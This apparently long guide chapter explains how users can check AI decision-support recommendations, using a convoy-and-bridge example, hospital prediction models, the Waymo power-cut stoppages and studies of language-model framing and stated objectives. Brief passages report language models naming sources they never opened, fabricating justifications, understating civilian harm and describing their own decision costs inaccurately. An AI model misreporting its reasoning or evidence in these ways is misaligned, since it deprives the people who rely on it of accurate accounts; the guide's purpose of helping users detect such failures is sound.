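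The best argument that decoys can be detected is that a hider has to fool many sensors at once, and keep doing so. If a decoy has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests (shape, heat, radar return, radio traffic and movement), it has only about a 3% chance of passing all five. Software can run these comparisons on thousands of objects day and night, which people cannot do.

AI could also help invent new sensors. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to locate nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, and AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that this research could change the nuclear balance by the mid-2030s. This forecast about machines that do not exist yet is the hardest part of the case to answer, because nobody can design a decoy for a sensor they don't know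 about.

Geist replies that more data does not settle which data to believe. Software needs a rule for discounting unreliable reports, and that rule has to come from outside the reports. Similarly, the convoy's leader could not determine *q* from messages on the phone line, however many there were.

He also argues that combining the data may take too long. Suppose a satellite, a radar and a radio intercept station each list 20 objects, and the software has to work out which entries refer to the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the three lists. Some methods avoid trying them all, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time.

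As Lin points out, this limit applies to the worst case. Typical battlefields may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This seriously weakens the argument from complexity, but less so when an opponent looks for cases that the software handles badly. A system's average performance in ordinary exercises would not reveal those cases.

Geist's point about how the other side responds seems stronger. Hiders can use AI too, because they know their own forces and can test decoys against a simulation of the finder's sensors. Geist and Blumenthal call automated planners of such deception "fog of war machines". They concede that commanders have often avoided deception because it uses up resources and backfires when the enemy sees through it. Automation may reduce the resources needed, but the finder can still learn what to look for from a failed decoy.

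*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report predicts that a clever hider with cheap decoys will keep a much richer finder uncertain. The report supports Geist less than it appears to, because he worked at RAND when he wrote with Blumenthal and the report uses their term.

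Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a compatible view from economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, as Georgia Tech summarises. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that both may be scarce in war. They expect data and judgment to become "attractive targets" (abstract, quoted in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022), because an opponent who cannot match a military's AI can still corrupt its inputs. They also expect more confusion and friction, but their argument doesn't show that hiders will usually win.

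Geist's case is convincing for nuclear forces because an attacker must find almost every launcher to disarm a nuclear power. With an independent 95% chance of finding each of 20 launchers, the chance of finding them all is only 36%. The case is much less convincing for an army in the field, because finding 19 of 20 tanks in a conventional battle would be a great success. AI could therefore help the finder a great deal there without ever giving a complete picture.

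Public evidence cannot settle the dispute, because armies often don't know what their sensors missed and don't publish what they do know. A buyer can still ask a supplier how the system performed when an opposing team knew about the system's sensors and had time to prepare.

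## How to check what data the system could reach

The convoy's planning system displays "bridge open, no conflicting information found". The leader knows how old the drone's sighting is and has considered who might have planted a report. But someone may have recorded the bridge's collapse somewhere the system never searched.

### Four reasons for an empty search

Suppose the bridge fell at 14:00. At 15:25 the system could still have no report of it for any of these reasons:

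- Nobody saw it fall, so the data does not exist.
- A police officer saw it and wrote it in a log that has no connection to the planning system.
- An army drone filmed it, but the medical organisation's account has no permission to view military footage.
- A scout's report reached headquarters at 15:05, just after the three-hourly transfer, and will wait there until 18:00.

The leader needs to do something different in each case.

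| Why the system has no report | Question to ask | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The data does not exist | Has anyone looked at the bridge since 11:40? | Send someone to look |
| The system has no connection to the data | Who else keeps records on this area? | Phone them |
| The system may not read the data | Which sources refuse this account or hide records from it? | Ask someone with access for a yes or no |
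| The data has not arrived | When did the last transfer finish, and what has come in since? | Get the waiting report by phone |

The leader should ask people about recent sightings, because the software can use only the observations that reached it. For example, the analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab school was stored in a tool with no link to the targeting database. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two systems for remarks on imagery lacked that link, so connecting one of them might not have been enough.

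Lack of permission is often the hardest reason for missing data to notice. Many databases leave out records that a user isn't allowed to see instead of showing a refusal, since even the existence of a record can be secret. An officer with access to the footage may still be able to say whether the bridge is usable, without releasing the footage itself.

A quick test is to search for a record that certainly exists, such as yesterday's police entry about a checkpoint. If the system can't find that entry, its failure to find a report about the bridge isn't evidence that no report exists. If it does find the entry, the connection and the permission both work, at least for that kind of record, but today's reports may not be searchable yet.

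### What "no conflicting information found" is worth

As with a silent sensor, the value of an empty search depends on the chance, *f*, that the search would have found a report if the bridge had fallen. Before the search, the bridge has a 66% chance of standing when the convoy arrives at 15:50.

If the system searched nearly every place where a report might be, *f* could be 80%. Assuming that nobody files a false report of a collapse, the chance that the bridge stands rises to 91%, and the expected time by the short route falls from 42 minutes to 26. If the system searched one database that rarely covers this road, *f* might be 10%. The chance would then be 68% and the expected time 41 minutes, so the leader would have learned almost nothing from the search.

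Estimating *f* requires a list of the sources the system searched. A useful list also includes the sources it didn't search: "Searched: headquarters database, complete to 15:00. Not searched: police log (no connection), army footage (no permission)." If a language model writes the summary, the list should come from the software's search log, because a model can name a source it never opened.

### Hospital models in development and in use

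A system may also lose access to data it had during development. Developers usually build hospital prediction models from a research database with complete records of past patients. On a ward, the model has only the data that has arrived by the time it makes its prediction.

Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 05:00, the model calculates the patient's risk at 06:00, and the laboratory returns the result at 07:30. The research database files the result under 05:00, so a developer who selects everything dated before 06:00 will include a result that the model could not have had. The developer needs the arrival time of each result to reconstruct what data the model could have used. Users still need the observation time to judge how old a value is.

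Ötleş and colleagues measured the effect in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), using a model that predicted infections caught in hospital. They ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021 and compared the results with a test on the previous year's stored records. The model ranked patients almost as well live. It had a 0.767 chance of ranking a patient who became infected above one who did not, down from 0.778 in the earlier test. Its stated probabilities were less accurate, and its Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

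The researchers also extracted the stored records for the same year as the live test. This let them separate changes in patients and care from changes in how the model got its data, which turned out to be the main cause. A hospital can repeat this comparison with any model if it saves the model's live inputs. Retraining on data from newer patients would not necessarily help, because that data would come from the same research database.

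In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, an American company that supplies hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. A blood culture order helps predict sepsis, but it exists only because a doctor already suspects an infection, so it isn't available when a warning would help most.

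### Why sending more reports can make the picture older

Data that has not arrived is often waiting in a queue. Suppose one radio operator relays reports about the bridge to the convoy, one at a time and in the order they come in. Sending reports more often can leave the convoy's leader less well informed, as Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) showed in *Real-time status*.

The *age of information* is the current time minus the observation time of the newest report received. It grows by a minute every minute until a newer report arrives, then drops to the age of that report, which is more than zero because the report took time to arrive. To get the age at use, the leader adds the time until the convoy reaches the bridge.

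For a single queue that handles reports in order of arrival, the average age is

mean age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

- μ (mu) is the service rate, the average number of reports the operator can relay per minute of work. The average time to relay one report is therefore 1/μ.
- ρ (rho) is the load, the average number of reports that come in per minute divided by μ. It is also the share of the time that the operator is busy. It must be below 1, or the queue grows without limit.

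Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the time to relay a report, 1/ρ for the gap between reports, and the last term for the wait in the queue. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random moments, that relay times vary randomly following an exponential distribution, and that each report is fresh when it joins the queue.

The table assumes an average relay time of one minute. The last column shows a different rule, under which the operator finishes the current report but keeps only the newest of those waiting.

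| Load | Reports an hour | Mean age, in order of arrival | Mean age, keeping only the newest waiting report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 11.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| 50% | 30 | 3.5 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The leader's information is out of date at 10% load because reports are rare, and at 90% load because they wait in a queue. Its mean age is lowest at a load of about 53%, when the operator is idle 47% of the time. Keeping the operator busier than that would make the information older.

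Measuring the delay on the link would miss the problem at low load. At 10% load, a report takes an average of only 1.1 minutes to get through, but the leader's newest information is 11 minutes old on average.

All of these ages grow in proportion to the relay time. If a clerk takes an average of 20 minutes to verify each report, the mean age is 70 minutes at half load and about 3 hours and 24 minutes at 90%, which is long enough to matter for the bridge.

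*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the research that followed, compares several ways to run the queue. If relay times vary at random, as assumed here, interrupting the current report whenever a newer one comes in lowers the age further. But if every report takes exactly a minute, constant interruptions can keep almost any report from getting through. If the observer instead waits until the operator is free, then looks again and sends a new report at once, the mean age is two minutes, or one and a half if relay times are fixed.

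Throwing away older reports makes sense only when the leader needs the current state. Someone may later need those reports to estimate how often bridges fall, so the observer should keep copies and send them when the link has little traffic.

A system can also save link capacity by choosing which inputs to update. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for this in *Towards World Model–Empowered Integrated Sensing, Communication, and Decision for Complex Unmanned Systems*, which covers networks of drones, satellites and ground robots. The network requests a new observation when a weighted sum of an input's age and the uncertainty of the system's prediction passes a threshold. Under such a rule, the convoy's system would use the link to check the bridge and would rarely use it to check the long route, which is always open.

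### What to do when the link fails

If the link fails completely, the age of every remote input keeps rising until contact returns. Nobody can send new instructions during that time, so someone has to choose the degraded mode in advance. A drone that carries blood to a clinic could use any of these:

| Degraded mode | What the drone does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lands at once | It may come down in a river |
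| Hold | Circles where it is | The battery may run out before contact returns |
| Continue on the last orders | Flies on to the clinic | The clinic may have closed or come under fire |
| Delay-safe actions only | Does only what is safe in every situation that could have arisen since the last update | Few useful actions may be left |

Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, for example when a car is on a railway crossing. The right mode may also change during a trip. The drone could turn back if it loses contact in the first half of the flight and continue if it loses contact later. The people waiting at the clinic need to know which mode applies.

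### Actions that are safe despite a delay

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, show how to calculate delay-safe actions. A *shield* is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Ordinary shields assume that they know the current state of the world, whereas theirs works with observations that are up to a fixed number of steps old. It works as follows:

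1. Describe the situation as a game between the system and its surroundings. List the possible states, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, the moves each side can make, and the states that count as unsafe.
2. For each state, find every action after which the system can still avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the other side does. At this point, ignore the delay.
3. Repeat the calculation for a delay of one step, then two, and so on up to the longest expected delay. The shield now has to choose from an old state and the list of actions that the system has taken since. A state that the system cannot keep safe with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the program can drop it before continuing. This saves a great deal of computing.
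4. During operation, take the last observed state and the actions since then. If the proposed action is on the safe list for that combination, let it through.
5. Otherwise, choose a replacement from the safe list. To do this, the shield works out every state the world could have reached by now and picks the action with the best average score over those states. One possible score is the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state.

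In one test, a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction in each half-second step. If the car receives the pedestrian's position three steps late, the shield has to allow for positions up to three metres from the last one received.

In a simplified example, a car travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and must slow to 2 metres per second before it comes within 5 metres of the pedestrian. Slowing down takes 4 seconds and 24 metres, and in that time the pedestrian can come 8 metres closer. Without a delay, the car has to start braking when the pedestrian is 24 + 8 + 5 = 37 metres away. With the three-step delay, it has to start when the pedestrian's last observed position is 40 metres away.

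The researchers tested the shields in a driving simulator with a deliberately reckless automated driver. The car avoided a collision in every intersection scenario they tried and never broke the safety rule for pedestrians. But in the pedestrian test, rounding in the model sometimes left the shield with no action it could prove safe.

Longer delays made the system more cautious. In a separate test, a robot collected treasure on a grid while a simulated child chased it. With current observations, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened about 91 times. With a three-step delay, the robot stayed safe but collected 26.8 treasures, more than a third fewer, and the shield intervened 122 times. The calculation also takes longer as the delay grows. For the two cars, it took 13 seconds with a one-step delay and 167 seconds with a three-step delay.

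The guarantee depends on the assumptions in the model. This shield could fail if a pedestrian runs faster than two metres per second or an image arrives later than the assumed maximum. If the link breaks, the delay has no maximum, so the set of possible states keeps growing until stopping may be the only safe action left, or until no action is safe. A vehicle that loses contact should therefore head for a place where it can stop safely while it still has a safe way to get there.

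For the convoy, suppose that "safe" means arriving within an hour. The long route is then safe whether or not the bridge is standing, but the short route is unsafe if the bridge is down. The convoy therefore could not take the short route under the rule, even if the report will be only one minute old when the convoy reaches the bridge and the chance that the bridge has fallen is about 1 in 600. With a report one hour old, following the rule would add an average of 19 minutes to each trip. That delay may be justified if a late arrival would kill a patient. For ordinary supplies, the age limit worked out earlier is a better guide.

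### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets. The cars were still connected to the company, but were waiting for responses from people who had more requests than they could handle.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first public account, explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a sudden surge of requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

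Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal, and some stood at intersections until they got an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

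In the filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes and stated that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. These figures do not show how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal, because Waymo included stops caused by traffic and other drivers. Waymo also gave no typical length for the stops, so a car that drove on by itself may have blocked a junction for two minutes or much longer.

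City officials described a more serious disruption at a hearing in March. They said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A video shown at the hearing included fire engines stuck behind Waymo cars. The head of the city's emergency department said her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. She also said city crews had to move many of the cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two that emergency workers moved.

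The company has about 70 remote assistants, and a team of that size can quickly fall behind. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars are on the road, all 70 assistants are on duty, and each answer takes a minute.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Time to get an answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 1 minute | About 50 |
| 10 minutes | About 1.4 minutes | About 100 |
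| 5 minutes | About 6.4 minutes | About 450 |

Between the first two rows, the assistants reach their limit of 70 answers a minute. After that, every extra request makes the cars wait longer. The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new requests.

A request for confirmation is sensible when a single car meets a broken traffic light, and Waymo says it introduced the checks early on, when it was being especially cautious. During a power cut, however, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason, and staff numbers based on an average day do not allow for this. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for compulsory backup teams.

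The stoppages also show the limits of judging safety one vehicle at a time. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, so a shield that checks only for collisions would allow it, even if the car kept a fire engine from reaching a fire. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another, so workers may have needed to release them in a particular order. A system that treats each car as independent would have difficulty finding that order.

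Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as without power, so cars there can cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation. This should help more than hiring a few extra assistants, because it removes most of the requests. But the mark is another input that can be wrong or out of date. On the day of the power cut, the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and a fleet that relied on them might have gone back to requesting confirmation too early.

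The change also covers only one kind of emergency. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It is unclear whether those cars were waiting for remote assistants. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio.

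## How to check what the recommendation was trying to achieve

The system may recommend the wrong route even if every report on the convoy's screen is recent, genuine and complete. Its ranking depends on a goal, such as the shortest trip; constraints that rule out some routes; a time horizon that sets how far ahead consequences count; and a guess at what other people want. Someone may have chosen these settings months ago for a different job.

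### One report, two best routes

Suppose the report on the bridge will be one hour old when the convoy arrives. The bridge then has a 90% chance of standing, and the expected travel time is 26 minutes by the short route, which crosses the bridge, and 45 minutes by the long one. A system that minimises expected time recommends the short route.

Now suppose the convoy is carrying a patient who must reach surgery within 60 minutes. The long route always gets the patient there in time. The short route does so only 90% of the time, because a crew that finds the bridge down takes 85 minutes. The long route is now the better choice, although the data is the same.

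| Deadline | On time by the short route | On time by the long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100% | 100% | Short, because it is faster on average |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 100% | Long |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 0% | Short |

A tighter deadline can favour the riskier route. With 30 minutes left, only the bridge gives the patient a chance. Marking the trip "urgent" is therefore too vague, and the leader needs to enter the deadline in minutes.

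### What would change the first choice

To find such reversals, the leader can ask what the system minimised, what it treated as forbidden, and what change to its goal would make it rank another option first.

The last question often has a numerical answer. Suppose the system counts an arrival after 60 minutes as *L* extra minutes of travel. With the one-hour-old report, the short route scores 26.2 + 0.095*L* and the long route scores 45. The two are equal when *L* is about 198 minutes, so the leader only has to judge whether a late arrival is worse than an extra three hours and 18 minutes on the road. It clearly is for the patient, but probably isn't for a load of blankets.

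Forbidden options are harder to notice because the software may never show them. Suppose a third road takes 30 minutes and is always open, but the software leaves it out because of an old rule against driving past an army post. The leader assumes there are only two routes. A better display would list the third road with the rule that excludes it, who set the rule and when. Some rules should hold regardless of the consequences, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, but others are just old preferences.

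The time horizon can also change the choice. Suppose the convoy makes ten trips with patients, each time reaching the bridge an hour after its previous crossing. A leader might accept a 10% risk of a late arrival on one trip. Over all ten, the chance that the crew finds the bridge down at least once is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. A system that ranks routes one trip at a time does not show this cumulative risk.

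The ICRC notes that more complex planning involves more assumptions and makes them harder to show to the user. The leader may not have time to read a full list, so it is more useful to show the smallest change in the assumptions that would alter the first choice.

### When a system predicts the wrong thing well

Developers often can't measure the real goal, so they use something measurable in its place. Travel time, for example, is a stand-in for the patient's survival.

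The best-known case of a stand-in measure failing comes from American health care, where software helps choose which patients get extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial product that predicted health costs instead of illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

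The study covered one algorithm at one academic hospital, with 49,618 patients. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year in the United States.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends asking before deployment what the predicted quantity measures, and for whom. Here, that would have meant comparing predicted costs with actual illness in each group of patients.

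When a model predicts a stand-in for the real goal, extra inputs can even make its recommendations worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same hospital data to train two models to predict future costs. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the support programme had.

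They also worked out when an extra input does harm. Call the real goal *Y*, the stand-in *Y*′, the inputs already in use *X* and the extra input *Z*. If the prediction is linear in *Z*, adding *Z* makes predictions of the real goal worse whenever

average of Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and average of Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs

When a system optimizes a stand-in for the real goal, an extra input can make its recommendations worse if, among cases that otherwise look the same, the input rises with the stand-in and falls with the real goal, or the reverse. For example, if two patients have the same health records, the one with higher past costs may simply have better access to care. Fresher and more complete inputs therefore do not correct a badly chosen stand-in, though more data generally helps if the stand-in differs from the real goal only by independent random error.

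Choosing a different goal can change the ranking almost completely. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State who were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how much support was likely to reduce that risk. For example, a comatose patient on a ventilator is at high risk but can gain little from a phone call about medication.

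The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by 20.4%. Two unrelated rankings would share about a third of their top patients, or a fifth if the overlap is measured as a share of all patients in either top third, so the rankings for the two goals matched no better than chance.

Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients a month than the 188 expected. This effect is surprisingly large because only 31% of patients took part in the programme, and the estimated reduction among them was 208 visits per 1,000. If nobody else benefited, the reduction across the whole group should have been about 64. The margins of error might explain the gap, but so might other differences between the clinics, because the researchers did not assign them at random. All but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme.

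The new goal is also still a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit. The company earns money from the savings when emergency visits and hospital stays fall, so a patient whose life would improve but who would need just as many visits and stays may rank low.

### Orders that changed after setup

Suppose the convoy is carrying blankets at 09:00, and a planner sets the system to minimise travel time. At 13:00, headquarters reassigns the vehicles to carry the surgical patient, but nobody changes the setting. The system would still be using the 09:00 setting even if every sighting of the bridge were only a minute old.

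Waymo's cars had trouble during the San Francisco power cut partly because they were still following a rule from an earlier, more cautious period.

In the Washington State study, staff received a ranked list of patients every month without knowing which goal had produced it. The researchers withheld the goal to keep the comparison fair. In ordinary use, withholding it would be a fault, because staff could not tell if a list still followed last month's priority.

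CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. For this to work, each goal and constraint needs a date and the name of someone who can confirm it, just as a sighting needs an observation time. A new order should prompt a new ranking, even without new observations.

The new ranking should also show what the change makes worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical targeting system that must produce new options using only the aircraft already nearby. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the system displays a new estimate of civilian harm beside the new plan. Without it, an officer might approve the new plan based on the old estimate.

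### Guesses about opponents and the public

The convoy's figures assume that bridges fall at a steady rate, regardless of which one the convoy uses. But an armed group that wants to stop the convoy could learn that the system always chooses the faster route, and wait there every time.

Predicting the group's next move may be impossible. Probasco and colleagues compare such predictions to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors, where some uncertainty remains however much data the system has. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A forecast of where a shell will land therefore deserves more trust than one of where the gun crew will go next.

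The leader can instead choose a plan that depends less on the guess. If the group can watch only one route, a leader who chooses a route by coin toss will meet the ambush half the time, whichever route the group watches. The expected trip time rises from 26 minutes to about 36. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how likely an ambush is, but the leader no longer needs to predict where it will be.

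Training can also build in assumptions about opponents. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system that developers reward for decisions consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

Assumptions about the public can be just as wrong. The ICRC warns of systems that fail to account for how civilians behave in war, including those who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers. A system that treats every armed person as a fighter will misclassify these civilians even if it detects their weapons perfectly. In the Washington State study, the benefit ranking estimated what would happen if a patient took part, but more than two-thirds of patients did not. Some may have distrusted the caller or never received the call.

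### How language models fill in missing goals

A leader who types "best route to the clinic" into a chatbot has left out the deadline, so the reply can be either a question about the deadline or a route based on an assumed one.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether models could identify a person's missing goals in planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. The models received only some of a simulated person's goals, along with the plan the person expected, and had to name the full set. None asked a question first, but the prompt requested an answer, which may have discouraged questions.

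With the better of two prompts, Gemma found 30 to 49% of the missing goals, depending on the type of puzzle, and Qwen found 44 to 75%. In 5 to 25% of their answers, these models also added goals that the person did not have. Telling the models to ask questions first greatly improved the results in some types of puzzle. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better, but adding "ask me about anything that would change the ranking" takes the leader very little effort.

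Even when the goal is clear, the wording of a question can affect the advice, such as whether it gives a 90% chance of arriving on time or the equivalent 10% chance of arriving late. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, with the odds worded as success or as failure. The wording changed the answer (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of cases. In a smaller test, answers changed in only about 7% of cases when the same wording was repeated.

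Models rarely switched directly between yes and no (0.63%). Most often, a model answered "uncertain" when the question stressed success and "no" when it stressed failure. That difference still matters because a leader might investigate further after "uncertain" but drop the option after "no".

In a test of three models, giving both probabilities together reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, while telling the models to look past the wording reduced them only to 22.8%. The convoy's system should therefore always show "90% on time, 10% late". This makes the advice more consistent, though not necessarily better.

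More background information is a less reliable remedy. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read up to four information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Gain-loss wording still affected their choices in 10 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and another 6 were inconclusive. The study also cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wording. But GPT-5 changed its answer in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, perhaps because it could answer "uncertain". A buyer should test the exact model and type of question.

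Users can also reveal which answer they want in how they word a request. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. "Rank the routes for arrival within 60 minutes" is safer than "Is the bridge our best option?" because it doesn't suggest a preferred route.

### When to believe a stated objective

The leader can skip these checks if the system's explanation states its objective and the software copies that statement directly from the settings that produced the ranking. For example, a conventional route planner can print "minimised expected minutes, no deadline, one trip", and the leader can rely on this as long as the list also includes any rules that removed options beforehand.

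If a language model both ranks the options and writes the explanation, that explanation is much weaker evidence of what the recommendation was trying to achieve. CSET warns that such models may fabricate justifications.

Users can check a model's stated objective against its decisions. Suppose the stated objective treats a missed disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the model must diagnose either disease or no disease, it should diagnose disease whenever the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. If it does so only above 33%, its decisions imply that a missed disease is only about twice as bad as a false alarm.

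Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this kind of comparison on four medical tasks in which models could also defer the diagnosis. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The costs the models reported matched 24 to 58% of their decisions, while the costs the researchers inferred from the decisions matched 61 to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but the models' own accounts still explained their decisions poorly.

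Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. Decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Adding the true probability of disease to the prompt made decisions more consistent, but the models also acted as if deferring had become more costly. Updating the facts given to a model can therefore also change the goal its decisions reflect.

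*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also found that, in simple decisions between two options, models' reports only partly identified what drove their choices. The best evidence to the contrary is *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which trained models to give precise, random weights to the features of each option. It compared the weights the models reported with those implied by 5,000 choices and concluded that models can describe what drives their decisions. Such a model may accurately report clear numerical preferences from training but still misreport how it weighed a medical trade-off that nobody defined.

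The convoy's leader can test a stated objective by running the system three times with the same one-hour-old report and deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 minutes. A system that prioritises meeting the deadline, then saving time, should choose the short route for the 30-minute deadline, the long route for 60 and the short route for 90. If it chooses the short route every time, it is probably still minimising travel time, even if its explanation gives a different objective.

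Passing this test would show that the system follows its stated objective, but the objective could still be wrong. The health-care algorithm's developers, for example, could have truthfully said that it predicted costs.

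## Whether to act, wait or look again

After these checks, the convoy's leader may still doubt an input, such as a sighting of the bridge that will be three hours old when the convoy gets there. The leader can rely on the sighting, take the long route, or send someone to look at the bridge first. Looking takes time, so the leader needs an estimate of how much time it is likely to save.

### What a second look is worth

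The value of information is the expected result of a decision made with the information, minus the expected result without it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, showed how to calculate it in a 1966 paper that appears in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one uncertain fact, and worked out the most a decision-maker should pay to hear it, which is also the most that any real check of that fact can be worth.

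Suppose a check settles whether the bridge will be standing when the convoy arrives, and let *p* be the chance that it will. After the check, the leader takes the short route (20 minutes) if the bridge stands and the long one (45 minutes) if it doesn't, which averages 45 − 25*p* minutes. Without the check, the leader takes whichever route has the lower expected time, either 85 − 65*p* or 45. The average saving is therefore

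40(1 − *p*) minutes if the short route is better without a check

25*p* minutes if the long route is better without a check

| Age of the report on arrival | Better route without a check | Average saving from a perfect check | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Short | 3.8 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 3 hours | Short | 10.4 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 6 hours | Long | 13.7 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

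The leader should look again only if the check loses less than it saves. The last column is for a scout who reports just before the convoy leaves. Its values are lower because the bridge can still fall while the convoy waits and during the 20-minute drive.

The benefit of checking a report rises with the report's age, then falls. The saving peaks at 15.4 minutes when the report is 4.9 hours old, the age limit worked out earlier, because the two routes are then equally good. After 24 hours it falls to 2.3 minutes, because the bridge has almost certainly gone and the leader would take the long route anyway.

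These savings are averages. With a three-hour-old report, the check saves 40 minutes in 26% of cases and nothing in the other 74%. A leader who checks before every trip will find that most checks make no difference, even though checking saves time overall.

Averages also suit only a leader who doesn't mind risk. For people who do, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* says one standard measure of information's value is the most they should pay for it. *Value of Information*, on the forum LessWrong, says such calculations usually assume a complete and unbiased model. The convoy's model has only two routes and one bridge, so the calculation leaves out the value of a scout noticing an ambush or a third road.

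### Checks that cannot change the choice

A check has no value if the leader would choose the same route whatever the result. For example, if the patient has to arrive within 30 minutes, only the short route can be fast enough, so the leader would choose it regardless of any news about the bridge.

An unreliable source can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose the report will be three hours old and the leader can phone a villager who is right 60% of the time. If the villager says the bridge is down, its chance of standing falls from 74% to 66%. That is still above the 61.5% at which the routes are equal, so the leader would take the short route whatever the villager said. A source that is right 95% of the time would save an average of 8.9 minutes. Before calling, the leader can check whether a bad answer would change the decision.

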